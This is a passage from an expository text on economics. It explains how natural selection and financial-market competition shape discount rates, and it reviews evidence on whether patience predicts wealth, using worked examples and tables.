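The lineage that stops adding machines when their return falls to 2% a year can consume the most, so it can support the most children. The lineage that keeps adding them until the return falls to 0% is richer, but its last machines earn less than the 2% a year it needs to equip its new members, so it has to consume less to maintain its capital per person.

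The "golden rule" is the saving rate that allows the most consumption. Hansson and Stuart found that agents favoured by natural selection follow it, as if they gave every generation equal weight. Selection therefore favours a discount rate equal to the population growth rate. If the population is not growing, that rate is zero, the same rate Ramsey defended on ethical grounds.

Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate the rate at between zero and a few per cent a year. He also points out that rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires.

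Hansson and Stuart suggested that harsh climates favour people who like to save, and that this might explain why regions with hard winters escaped subsistence first. But in their account, the savers live in thinly populated places, whereas productive regions in a subsistence economy should be crowded. Collins thinks one might have to assume that the first settlers' preferences changed little as their regions filled up.

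### Rogers and the half-related daughter

Hansson and Stuart treated children as genetic copies of their parents. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, dropped this assumption. He considered a mother who gives something up now so that her daughter will have more in T years, when the daughter will be as old as the mother is today. Because they benefit at the same age, each has the same amount of reproductive life ahead of her. But if the mother carries a rare gene, the chance that her daughter carries it too is only one half. If the population grows at the rate n, a benefit T years later also counts for less, by the factor e^(−nT). A gene for making the sacrifice neither spreads nor dies out if

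cost to the mother = ½ × e^(−nT) × benefit to the daughter

The benefit must therefore be 2e^(nT) times the cost. At an interest rate of r, savings grow by the factor e^(rT), so

r = (ln 2)/T + n

Rogers took a generation length of 28.9 years from Taiwanese records of 1906 and assumed that prehistoric populations hardly grew. This gives a rate of time preference of 2.4% a year, close to long-term interest rates after inflation. Saving for a granddaughter gives the same yearly rate, because she is half as closely related as a daughter but benefits a generation later.

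Natural selection should lead young adults to discount short delays more steeply than long ones, because their remaining fertility is about to fall. Rogers used nineteenth-century birth records from Utah to calculate that a woman of 20 should discount the next five years at 5.9% a year and the next twenty at an average of 3.2%. Higher mortality made little difference, because a population with high mortality must also have high fertility to avoid shrinking.

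### Why the 2% does not follow

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment with the same title as Rogers's paper, Robson and Szentes (2008) accept his general approach but reject his interest rate. His equation holds only if mothers save for their daughters in the way he describes. If the best amount to save is zero, the equation becomes an inequality, like the Euler equation for Becker's households without capital, and no longer determines r.

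The equation cannot hold for most mothers, because one market interest rate cannot make mothers of different ages indifferent at once. A woman of 20 with a newborn daughter must wait 20 years for the daughter to reach the age the mother is now, and a woman of 30 must wait 30. With no population growth, the younger woman is indifferent at an interest rate of 3.5% and the older woman at 2.3%.

Robson and Szentes illustrate this with imaginary people who live for at most three years and receive resources only at age two. Two-year-olds save for their newborn children, who consume the savings at age one, when they are younger than their mother was when she saved. The return needed to make saving worthwhile depends on how much consumption improves survival at each age, as well as on relatedness.

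The example also shows what is wrong with how Rogers valued survival. He used R. A. Fisher's "reproductive value", which counts the births a person can still expect and discounts them by population growth. This treats all children as equally valuable. But a child born to a three-year-old inherits nothing, unlike one born to a two-year-old, and is less likely to survive. The measure therefore overstates what a two-year-old gains by keeping resources to reach age three, and it predicts too little saving.

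Rogers also left out the chance that the daughter dies before she receives anything. Relatedness still affects how much parents should save, but it does not by itself imply any particular interest rate. It may be luck that Rogers's figure came close to actual rates.

### Deaths that strike everyone at once

*The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) examines how people should discount their own future births. Someone who postpones a birth by a year may die first, and the rest of the population grows during that year. If individuals' deaths are independent of one another, selection favours discounting at the population's growth rate plus the mortality rate. With annual growth of 1% and mortality of 2%, the discount rate is 3% a year.

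The discount rate implied by mortality and population growth seems too low. Data on modern hunter-gatherers suggest that yearly mortality during human evolution ranged from about 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds, and average population growth was close to zero. Estimates of people's discount rates today run as high as 12% to 20%.

Epidemics, droughts and failed harvests kill many people at once, and this raises the rate. In the next invented example, ordinary causes kill 2% of people a year, and births keep the population constant in the long run. Occasional disasters kill equally at all ages. The middle column spreads the same average number of extra deaths randomly over individuals and years:

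| Disaster | Discount rate if the extra deaths strike individuals independently | Discount rate if they strike together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Kills half, every 50 years on average | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Kills 90%, every 100 years on average | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Kills 90%, every 50 years on average | 3.8% | 6.6% |

A population that loses 90% of its members once a century has to grow by 2.3% a year between disasters to recover. Someone who postpones a birth falls behind at that rate and also runs the ordinary 2% annual risk of dying, for a total of 4.3% a year. The risk of disaster adds no reason to have children sooner, because a disaster is as likely to kill a child already born as a parent who is still waiting.

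Hunter-gatherer groups today often grow by more than 2% a year, but the long-run average was near zero, so occasional population crashes are plausible. However, a discount rate of 12% would require a disaster that kills 90% of the population about every 23 years. Shared risk probably explains only part of the gap.

Another possible explanation is that early humans had little chance of collecting distant rewards. *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting* argues that nomadic foragers could hardly have predicted their circumstances more than a few weeks ahead. This uncertainty is a reason for a high effective discount rate, but not necessarily for a high ρ. Robson and Samuelson prefer to keep such risks separate from preferences unless the evidence requires otherwise.

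### Discounting at different ages

Natural selection may not produce the constant ρ that economists find convenient. Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, model a body that divides its energy between growth, survival and reproduction. A child who gets extra food today grows sooner, and a larger body can gather more food, so the gain compounds. The child's discount rate is the return on growth, which is high after birth and falls as the child approaches adult size. Childhood mortality does not affect the rate, because a child who dies before maturity leaves no offspring, no matter when the food arrived.

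For adults, the discount rate is the sum of mortality, population growth and the yearly percentage rise in the energy cost of a birth. If mortality is 1%, the population is not growing and the cost of a birth rises by 2% a year, the discount rate is 3%. Mortality and the cost of a birth both eventually rise with age, so the discount rate is U-shaped over a lifetime and lowest around or soon after maturity.

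Rogers had predicted almost the reverse, with ten-year-olds patient, young adults very impatient and older people in between. He cited studies in which college students discounted the future heavily and people near retirement did not. Small children's impatience fits Chu and colleagues' account better.

Differences in discount rates across ages explain why parents feed their children for so long. If a child's discount rate is 10% and its mother's is 3%, food adds more to the mother's eventual number of descendants if the child eats it than if she does. Such transfers partly even out discount rates across ages.

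### Crop yields and long-term orientation

The models so far were built to find a rate of time preference that humans share. Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, ask why some countries seem more patient than others, and suggest that farming made people more patient where it yielded the most.

"The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference" (2016) models people who can either live off the land as it is or plant crops and wait. Suppose living off the land yields 2 units in each of two periods, while planting leaves 1 unit in the first period and yields 8 in the second. With log utility, people plant if β, the weight they put on second-period utility, is above 0.5. They spend a fixed share of second-period income on raising children, so planters have four times as many children. If planters start as 1% of the population and children inherit their parents' β,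 the planters' descendants make up 72% after four generations.

Selection explains only part of the rise in patience in this model. In this example, people with a β of 0.6 and of 0.9 both plant and have equally many children, so selection does not favour the more patient. The lean first period does not reduce anyone's number of children either. Galor and Özak get further increases in patience by assuming that planters learn to wait and pass this on to their children, and that they learn more when harvests are better.

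To test the theory, "The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference" (2016) estimated how many calories a hectare could yield under rain-fed farming with few other inputs, for each cell of a worldwide grid. It used potential rather than actual yields because patient people might choose better crops, which would raise actual yields. For crops available before 1500, country averages ranged from 0.5 to 18 million kilocalories per hectare per year.

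Galor and Özak compared crop yields in 87 countries with an index of "long-term orientation" that runs from 0 to 100. Countries whose yields were one standard deviation higher scored 7.4 points higher after allowing for differences between continents. The figure rose to 13.3 points, about half a standard deviation of the index, when they also controlled for geography and used yields in the places where each population's ancestors had lived.

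Galor and Özak's best evidence comes from the Columbian Exchange, the spread of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. A new crop raised a region's potential yield only if it did better there than the best existing crop. They argue that, among places with similar yields before 1500, the size of this gain should have been unrelated to anything else about them. With controls for geography, a pre-1500 yield one standard deviation higher was associated with about 7 more points on the index, and a gain one standard deviation larger with about 9 more.

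This helps answer the objection that patient people had moved to good farmland, especially since the ancestry-adjusted results allow for migration after 1500. The results also held after controls for past population density, urbanisation and income. Among children of immigrants in the same host country, those whose parents came from high-yield countries were more long-term oriented. Yields in the parents' homeland also helped predict whether these children saved and whether they smoked.

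Marginal Revolution's *The agricultural origins of time preference* (2014) called an early version of the paper "highly speculative", and there are good reasons for caution. The index, which began with interviews of IBM employees, measures how much a culture values thrift and perseverance, so 13 points on it cannot be converted into a difference in ρ. Neighbouring countries also share both climate and culture, so the 87 countries amount to fewer than 87 independent observations.

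Among countries with equal yields, those that took up farming earlier also scored lower, by about 6 points for every 2,350 years. This counts against a theory in which farming makes people more patient. Galor and Özak reply that early states taxed harvests, which weakened the incentive to invest, and that the process was probably already complete almost everywhere.

It is also unclear whether selection was responsible, because their explanation combines selection with learning and the evidence does not separate the two. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* found cultural differences between rice and wheat farmers on two farms that had existed for only about 70 years. The study is about collectivism rather than patience, but it suggests that farming can change a culture within one lifetime, too fast for differences in family size to matter much.

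### Why offspring and wealth select different rates

In the table of lineages, the one that accepts a return of 0% holds the most capital, but the one that stops at 2% can support the most children. In the evolutionary models, consumption feeds children, so a lineage that saves too much has fewer of them. In Becker's economy, every household has exactly one heir, however much it consumes. Consuming more doesn't raise its future share of wealth, so the household with the lowest ρ ends up with all the capital. The same logic can apply to traders in financial markets, who also compete for shares of wealth.

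Death also affects natural selection differently from the accumulation of wealth. Selection adds mortality to the rate at which people discount future births, because a parent who dies has no more children. A fortune, however, can pass whole to one heir or stay in a perpetual trust.

Selection by offspring can also be very slow. Suppose 1% more consumption means 1% more surviving children. A lineage that stops saving at 2% would then need about 460 generations, or roughly 13,000 years, to grow from 1% to half of a population in which everyone else stops at 1%. Patient savers in the earlier example took 230 years to go from 1% to half of the wealth.

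Natural selection and capital accumulation can both favour patience up to a point. Galor and Özak cite evidence that richer people had more children in pre-industrial farming societies, so more patience could bring both wealth and descendants to people who saved less than the golden rule level. Above that level, more patience would bring more wealth but not more descendants. Selection could therefore keep most people's discount rates at a few per cent while capital went to those with the lowest rates.

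## Which traders survive in financial markets, 1992 to 2020

In Becker's model nobody faces uncertainty, so patience alone determines who ends up with the capital. Traders in financial markets also have to make forecasts, and a patient trader who forecasts badly may lose out to a less patient one who forecasts well. Since 1992, economists have worked out how much accuracy matters compared with patience.

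### The claim that bad forecasters lose their money

Economists first made the claim about firms. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 argued that firms need not know how to maximise profit, because those that happen to come closest will grow and the others will run out of money. Alchian added that the winners only have to do better than the other firms present, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. In 1964 Paul Cootner made the same argument about share prices. Traders who forecast better than average would get richer, their forecasts would carry more weight, and prices would move closer to the shares' true value.

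This was convenient for economists, who often assume that everybody forecasts correctly. But nobody had proved it, and in 1990 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann pointed out that "noise traders", who trade on meaningless signals, may take more risk than well-informed traders and so earn higher expected returns.

### The Kelly rule

Higher expected returns do not guarantee survival, as the earlier example of an investment that gains 60% or loses 50% each year showed. But an investor need not stake everything on it. She can put in part of her wealth and keep the rest in cash, restoring the same split every year:

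| Share of wealth invested | Expected return | Typical long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| One third | 1.7% | 0% |
| One half | 2.5% | −1.3% |
| All | 5.0% | −10.6% |

The Kelly rule, from a 1956 paper by John Kelly, is to choose the bets with the highest average growth in the logarithm of wealth. Here it means investing one sixth of one's wealth. Someone who invests everything has the highest expected return, but only because of a tiny chance of an enormous fortune.

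De Long and his co-authors argued in 1991 that a few lucky noise traders could keep the group rich even if most of them failed. In one example, a million investors who invested everything would probably get richer as a group for a century or more, because a few would have long winning streaks. But Blume and Easley show, in a similar model, that for any fixed number of noise traders, the group's share of wealth eventually goes to zero. The opposite result comes from taking the number of traders to infinity first, and then time.

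Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, whereas traders in a market set the odds by trading with each other. Blume and Easley's 1992 paper dealt with this case. Suppose traders bet on a coin by buying tickets that pay £1 on heads or £1 on tails. (Economists call such tickets Arrow securities.) The heads ticket costs q and the tails ticket 1 − q. If a trader saves the share δ of her wealth and spends the fraction a of her savings on heads, heads multiplies her wealth by δa/q and tails multiplies it by δ(1 − a)/(1 − q). If the true chance of heads is p, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

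ln δ + p ln(a/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))

This is largest when a = p, whatever the price. The Kelly rule in this market is therefore to divide one's savings between the tickets in proportion to their true probabilities.

Suppose two traders each bet £100 on a fair coin. The first puts £50 on each side. The second thinks heads is 60% likely, so puts £60 on heads and £40 on tails. A ticket that pays £1 if its side comes up then costs 55p for heads and 45p for tails. After heads, the first trader has £91 and the second £109. After tails, the first has £111 and the second £89. One head and one tail together raise the first trader's wealth relative to the second's by about 4%.

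The 1992 paper showed that if one trader's rule has the highest average growth rate, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader with log utility, correct beliefs and a β at least as high as anyone's saving rate follows such a rule. But a trader with correct beliefs and a different attitude to risk may sensibly choose other bets and lose out to traders whose rules would not be sensible for anyone.

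### Why attitude to risk drops out

The 1992 result was about rules for saving and betting. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) instead let traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. He found that if some traders forecast correctly, only those with correct forecasts survive among traders with the same discount factor β. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives when markets are complete and total output is bounded.

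With complete markets, traders can buy consumption in year t for use only if a particular history h has happened, at a price q(h). Trader 1 thinks this history has probability P₁(h), so one more unit adds β₁ᵗP₁(h)u₁′(c₁) to her expected wellbeing. In her best plan, every claim adds the same wellbeing per pound, since otherwise she would sell one and buy another. The same is true of trader 2. Dividing one condition by the other removes the price:

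u₁′(c₁)/u₂′(c₂) = K × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ × P₂(h)/P₁(h)

K is a constant that depends on their initial wealth. If each year's events are independent and have the same probabilities, the logarithm of the right-hand side rises in the long run by s₂ − s₁ a year. Here s is the trader's survival index:

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/b)

The sum is over every possible outcome in a year, where p is the outcome's true probability and b is the probability the trader assigns to it. This sum, called the relative entropy between truth and belief, is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the actual outcome was than the trader thought. It is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise.

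If trader 2 has the higher index, the ratio of marginal utilities grows without limit. Trader 2 can never consume more than the economy's total output, which is bounded, so his marginal utility cannot fall to zero. Trader 1's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which means that her consumption goes to zero. Her attitude to risk affects how fast this happens but not whether it does. (The proof assumes that the first crumb of consumption is worth an unlimited amount, as it is with log utility.)

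### Patience against accuracy

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin once a year, and one trader has a β of 0.97 and correct beliefs. The last column shows how patient a trader with wrong beliefs must be to tie with her:

| Believed chance of heads | Relative entropy | β needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.970 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.975 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.990 |
| 65% | 0.047 | None below 1 |

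A trader with a β of 0.99 who believes the chance of heads is 60% has an index of −0.03046, the same as a trader with a β of 0.97 who correctly believes it is 50%. The ten-point error lowers the index by as much as raising ρ by about two percentage points. If the first trader believed the chance was above roughly 62%, no β below 1 would raise their index to the second trader's.

With log utility, each head raises the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate one's by 22%, and each tail lowers it by 18%. A head and a tail almost cancel out, so neither trader steadily gains. After 100 tosses, the ratio of their fortunes will typically have risen or fallen by a factor of about seven. The price of a heads ticket keeps moving between about 50p and 60p. If the mistaken trader were extremely patient, with a β of 0.995, he would eventually own everything, and the price would settle permanently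 at the wrong level, 60p.

These numbers depend on how often people bet. If the coin were tossed every month instead of every year, the mistake would cost twelve times as much a year, but the advantage of being more patient would stay the same. Patience therefore matters most when traders rarely find out who was right.

A tie for the highest index does not guarantee survival. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that a trader whose beliefs lie between those of the other leading traders may vanish when each period has four or more possible outcomes. This is because the beliefs of some more extreme trader almost always fit past outcomes better. Even a trader with correct beliefs can vanish this way if more patient rivals tie with her.

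Copying the most successful trader does not guarantee survival either. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, considers two equally inaccurate traders who keep overtaking each other, and a third who copies whoever is ahead. The copier always switches slightly late, and the small losses eventually ruin her even without trading costs. A trader who instead adopts market prices as her beliefs buys a constant share of total output, much like an index fund. If the lead keeps changing and total output is constant, she dominates when everyone's EIS is below 1 and vanishes when it is above 1.

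Traders may also learn. Suppose two traders revise their beliefs about a coin by Bayes' rule. One estimates only the chance of heads, while the other also allows each toss to depend on the last. If the tosses are independent, both eventually forecast correctly, but the second trader's share of wealth still shrinks toward zero because estimating an unnecessary number makes her learn more slowly. With log utility, her wealth relative to the first trader's shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so it falls about tenfold between the 100th toss and the 10,000th.

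### Growth brings the EIS back

The proof requires total output to be bounded. If output grows forever, the dominant trader's marginal utility can fall towards zero, at a rate that depends on his utility function. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) gives an index for this case, based on each trader's patience, accuracy of beliefs and relative risk aversion. The trader with the lowest index survives.

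With a constant EIS and output growing at the rate g, a trader's index is approximately

ρ + relative entropy + g/EIS

By the Euler equation, ρ + g/EIS is the interest rate at which someone is content to let her consumption grow as fast as the economy. Three invented traders show how growth can change the winner:

| Trader | ρ | Relative entropy, per year | EIS | Index without growth | Index with 2% growth |
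|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and accurate | 1% | 0 | 0.5 | 1% | 5% |
| Less patient, accurate | 2% | 0 | 1 | 2% | 4% |
| Patient but mistaken | 1% | 1.4% | 1 | 2.4% | 4.4% |

Without growth, the first trader dominates. With 2% growth, she wants to enjoy some of the future growth now and saves too little, so her index is the highest of the three. The second trader then dominates, and if he were absent, the mistaken trader would dominate.

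Yan's index contains relative risk aversion because it equals 1/EIS in these utility functions. But Blume and Easley warn that the term "risk aversion" is misleading here, since the same thing would happen in an economy with no risk. If everyone has the same EIS, growth adds the same amount to every index, so patience and accuracy again determine who survives.

### How slowly bad forecasters vanish

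Selection works, but the calibrations in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* suggest that it is "excessively slow" even when everyone has the same preferences.

An invented example shows why. Suppose growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 3%, and one of two groups of traders believes the average is 2.5%. If beliefs follow the normal distribution, the relative entropy is the squared error divided by twice the variance, or 0.5²/(2 × 3²), which is 1.4% a year. If everyone has log utility and the two groups start with equal wealth, the mistaken group will typically still have a fifth of total wealth after 100 years, and 1% after about 330 years. It also has a one in five chance of being the richer group after 100 years.

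If two traders have log utility and are equally patient, the ratio of their wealth changes exactly as the odds on their beliefs would under Bayes' rule. Bad forecasters therefore cannot lose their money faster than evidence against them accumulates, and a century of data provides little evidence for choosing between forecasts that differ by half a percentage point. A lower EIS slows selection further, because people then bet less on their opinions. With an EIS of 0.1, the mistaken group's share of consumption would take about 3,300 years to fall to 1%.

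### Markets in which nobody can bet against a mistake

Accurate traders can win money from mistaken ones only if the two can bet against each other. Blume and Easley give an example in which the only asset turns every £1 into £2. An accurate trader knows this, but an optimist always expects £3. Both have an EIS of 2 and a β of about 0.35.

With a constant EIS, such a trader saves the share β^EIS × R^(EIS − 1) of her wealth, where R is the amount she expects back for each £1 saved. The accurate trader therefore saves a quarter and the optimist three eighths. Both earn the same actual return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's rises by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of the total after ten periods.

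Given her preferences, the accurate trader is right to save less than the optimist, because she expects a lower return. If she could sell him tickets that pay out only when the asset returns £3, she would make money at his expense. The example also depends on an EIS above 1, because at an EIS of 1 expected returns do not affect saving, and below 1 the optimist would save less than she does.

Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found in 2006 that a patient trader with correct beliefs can vanish in a market with only money and one risky asset. Nobody has a general rule for which incomplete markets produce such an outcome. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, report one exception from Sandroni's work, that traders with log utility and correct beliefs have an advantage even when markets are incomplete.

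### Recursive preferences

Standard utility functions tie risk aversion to the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), so a person who strongly dislikes risk must also strongly dislike uneven consumption over time. Recursive preferences let the two vary separately. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) shows that traders with less accurate beliefs can then dominate or coexist with more accurate ones, even in complete markets. This happens for many plausible parameter values when risk aversion is greater than 1/EIS. According to QuantEcon's lecture on the paper, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, this separation is the key mechanism.

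The Kelly rule, which maximizes long-run growth, helps to explain the result. Suppose shares return 6 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 18%, and two investors have a relative risk aversion of 10. One correctly expects the extra 6 points and puts about 19% of her wealth in shares. The other expects 9 points and puts in 28%. Under the Kelly rule, both would borrow to invest 185% of their wealth in shares. The optimist's mistake brings him closer to that share, so his investments grow about half a percentage point a year faster.

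With standard preferences, a risk aversion of 10 would mean an EIS of 0.1. The optimist would expect to be richer, so he would spend about 0.6 percentage points more of his wealth each year than the other investor and fall behind. With recursive preferences and an EIS of 1, both investors spend the same share of their wealth, so the optimist pulls ahead. But the example holds share prices fixed. As optimists get richer, they push prices up and returns down, which can stop them from taking over completely.

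### Very many traders

The earlier proofs compare a limited number of traders. Massari considers infinitely many in *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!* (2014), a draft of a paper published in 2019. In his main example, the traders in one group are identical and learn a coin's bias by Bayes' rule. Each trader in the other group is certain of a different bias and never learns, and together they cover every possible bias.

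Which group survives depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) that all traders share. If it is above 1, the learners vanish. If it is exactly 1, both the learners and the stubborn traders survive, and if it is below 1, the learners take over. Almost every stubborn trader thinks prices are wrong and expects to profit from them. With an EIS above 1, this expectation makes stubborn traders save more than learners do. Most of them lose their bets, but some always happen to hold a fixed belief close to the actual frequency of heads.

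If chance sets the coin's bias at the start and the learners know the odds of each possible bias, their beliefs are correct from the beginning, but they can still vanish from the market. The old claim therefore fails here for traders, since those who survive are simply lucky and nobody can tell in advance who they will be. It still holds for prices, which become accurate because the lucky traders are those whose beliefs turned out to fit the coin.

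### Surviving and moving prices

In other models, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003) found in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, bad forecasters can still affect prices significantly after losing nearly all their wealth. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) explain in *Market Selection* that the effect depends on how much a trader's share of consumption varies, not on its size.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units in a normal year and 80 in a slump, which has a 1% chance. A pessimist spends all his wealth on claims to 4 units in a slump. This leaves everybody else with 76 units in a slump instead of 80, which raises their marginal utility in a slump by two thirds if their relative risk aversion is 10. The price of insurance against slumps, measured in normal-year consumption, rises by the same proportion, although the pessimist owns only about 0.6% of all wealth. He consumes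 nothing in normal years and 5% of the total in a slump.

A trader can also survive without affecting prices. Blume and Easley describe a result by Scott Condie (2008) about traders who dislike unknown odds and judge each plan by the worst probabilities they consider possible. If such a trader has a safe income and total output carries no risk, he need not trade at all. He keeps his income forever, while traders with correct beliefs set the prices.

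## Evidence on whether patience predicts wealth, 1998 to the present

To test whether patient people end up richer, economists need data on both patience and wealth for the same people. Until recently they rarely had such data, so they began with an indirect test, asking how much people would have to differ in patience for a model to reproduce the actual distribution of wealth.

### Small differences in β and large differences in wealth

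The richest 1% of American households own about a third of all wealth and the poorest 60% own 2% or 3%, according to *The distribution of wealth and the marginal propensity to consume* (Carroll, Slacalek and colleagues, 2017). Aiyagari's model, in which equally patient people save only as a buffer against bad years, produces far less inequality than this.

Krusell and Smith (1998), in *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*, added differences in patience to a similar model. Each household has one of three discount factors, which correspond to a ρ of about 2.8%, 4.4% or 5.9% a year. At any time 80% of households have the middle value and 10% have each of the others. A household keeps an extreme value for 50 years on average, and Krusell and Smith thought of the change as a new generation taking over. The Gini coefficient in the last row is 0 if everybody owns the same amount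 and 1 if one household owns everything:

| | Same β for everybody | Three values of β | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth owned by the richest 1% | 3% | 24% | 30% |
| Share owned by the richest 20% | 35% | 88% | 79% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

A gap of three percentage points in the discount rate ρ is enough because the interest rate settles close to the lowest ρ, much as in Becker's economy. The less patient households keep little more than a buffer of savings.

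Carroll and colleagues modeled wage changes more realistically, including permanent rises and falls. In their model, every household has a quarterly β between roughly 0.98 and 0.99, or a ρ between about 4% and 8% a year. The model reproduces the distribution of wealth very well.

Such a fit is weak evidence by itself, because the modellers chose the values of β to produce it. But the model also predicts how much people spend when they receive money unexpectedly, which it was not built to match. In Carroll and colleagues' model, households spend between 20 and 40 cents of an unexpected dollar within a year, and most studies of real households find between 20 and 60 cents. Krusell and Smith's three-value model predicts only about 10 cents. Carroll's model comes closer because many of its households are slightly impatient and have few savings.

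Neither success shows that households differ in patience rather than in something else. Carroll and colleagues say that the patience parameter β stands in for many other things, such as age, attitudes to risk, expected wages and returns on savings. People who are optimistic about economic growth save less, as impatient people do, and Carroll and colleagues get the same results if households differ in optimism instead of patience.

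### Why equally patient people cannot have very unequal fortunes

Wealth is more unequal than income even among the very rich. A fortune ten times as large as another is about 30 times as rare, while an income ten times as large is between 100 and 1,000 times as rare. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, John Stachurski and Alexis Akira Toda proved that buffer saving alone cannot produce this gap.

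In such models the interest rate, r, stays below the rate at which people discount the future, ρ, so the rich run down their fortunes. If ρ is 3% and r is 2%, a large fortune shrinks by about 1% a year under log utility, before counting wages. Even a household that saved its entire wage could never own more than about 100 times the highest annual wage in the economy. Very large fortunes can therefore come only from very large incomes and must be at least as rare as those incomes.

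Differences in patience (β) do not produce larger fortunes in a model where everyone lives forever and no one's patience changes, because the interest rate r then falls below even the lowest discount rate ρ. To produce them, a model must also include births and deaths, patience that changes over time (as in Krusell and Smith's model), or risky returns on some savings.

Stachurski and Toda work out the case with births and deaths. If a fraction d of people die each year and everybody has log utility, a fortune ten times as large is rarer by a factor of about

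10^(d/(r − ρ))

where ρ belongs to the most patient people. With a 2% chance of death, r must be about 1.3 percentage points above ρ to give the factor of 30 seen in the data. That is a small gap, but a fortune that grows by 1.3% a year takes more than 170 years to become ten times as large. The model can wait that long because its people never age, so about 3% of them live to be 170. In reality, patience could produce such fortunes only if it lasted for generations, or if something else made them grow faster. Carroll and colleagues do get a similarly good fit from a version in which people age realistically, so differences in patience may still explain much of the inequality between ordinary households.

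### Danish savers and their tax records

Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, measured people's patience and then looked up their wealth. In February 2015, 3,620 Danes aged between about 31 and 42 made a series of choices online. In the main choices, each person had ten blocks of money, worth about $4 each, due in eight weeks. They could leave any of the blocks for another eight weeks and earn between 5% and 25% on them. The more blocks they left, the higher they scored for patience. One of each person's choices, picked at random, was for real money.

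The researchers linked these scores to tax records, which use data from banks, employers and mortgage lenders, rather than relying on what people said they owned. In every year from 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked on average 6 or 7 places out of 100 higher in wealth among people their age than the least patient third. The gap between the most and least educated thirds was about the same, and the gap between people with the richest and poorest parents was about twice as large.

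The next table compares the most patient person possible on this scale with the least patient:

| People compared | What the comparison allows for | Gap in wealth rank, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | Nothing | 11.4 |
| Everybody | Education | 9.6 |
| Everybody | 70 measures, including education, income, school grades, parents' wealth and attitude to risk | 8.5 |
| People with more than a month's income in liquid savings | The same 70 measures | 11.1 |
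| People with more than a month's income in liquid savings | The same, plus interest rates, share ownership and returns on shares | 7.7 |
| People with less than a month's income in liquid savings | The same 70 measures | −1.4, indistinguishable from zero |

About three quarters of the gap remains after allowing for the 70 measures. Epper and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that patient people are richer because they save more. The gap in wealth also widens steadily between the ages of 18 and 40, which fits this explanation. The last row is what we would expect from Becker's borrowing constraint, since people who want to borrow more but cannot will own about the same however impatient they are.

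But patience alone accounts for only about 1% of the variation in wealth rank. People's answers to such questions vary from day to day, which weakens the measured relationship, but even twice that figure would be small. This does not contradict the theory, which is about the very long run. Under log utility, savers whose ρ differs by two percentage points differ in wealth by only about 35% after 15 years, and many other things affect a 37-year-old's wealth.

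The choices also don't measure anyone's actual ρ. Taken at face value, they imply an average discount rate of between 39% and 51% a year, and someone who discounted the future that much would save hardly anything. Each extra percentage point in the implied rate was associated with at most 918 kroner less wealth, or about 0.2% of the median, but a one-point difference in ρ should have a far larger effect. Epper and colleagues therefore use the choices only to rank people by patience. The ranking is enough to show that patience and wealth are correlated, but not to test how fast patient people become wealthier than others.

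### Patience measured in childhood and youth

The experiment took place after people had accumulated their wealth, so wealth might have made them patient. To check this, Epper and colleagues used a 1973 survey in which 2,548 Danes aged 18 to 21 chose between three jobs. The first paid an average salary from the start, the second paid little for two years and well later, and the third paid very little for four years and very well later. In 2001, those who had chosen the third job ranked 7.7 places higher in wealth than those who had chosen the first.

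That makes it unlikely that wealth in middle age caused the whole relationship. But when the researchers allow for education, income, early wealth and family circumstances, the gap falls to 3.2 places, less than half its original size. They could not allow for parents' wealth, because Danish records do not identify most of the parents of people born before 1960. A student with rich parents can more easily accept four years on a very low salary, so some of the remaining gap may reflect family money.

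*Adolescent Time Preferences Predict Lifetime Outcomes* (Golsteyn, Grönqvist and Lindahl, 2014) uses a survey that asked Swedish 13-year-olds whether they would rather have 900 kronor now or 9,000 in five years, a return of 58% a year. Over the next five decades, the children who preferred to wait did better at school, had better health and earned more. Much of the advantage seems to have come through schooling, whereas in Ramsey's model the patient get ahead only by saving.

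The best-known studies of patience in children began in the late 1960s, when the psychologist Walter Mischel offered preschool children one treat now or two if they waited. In follow-ups with a few dozen of these children, those who had waited longer did better in school tests as teenagers. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, repeated the comparison with a larger and more varied group. Among children whose mothers had not finished college, the link between waiting and later test scores was half as strong as in the original studies. Adjusting for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability reduced it by another two thirds.

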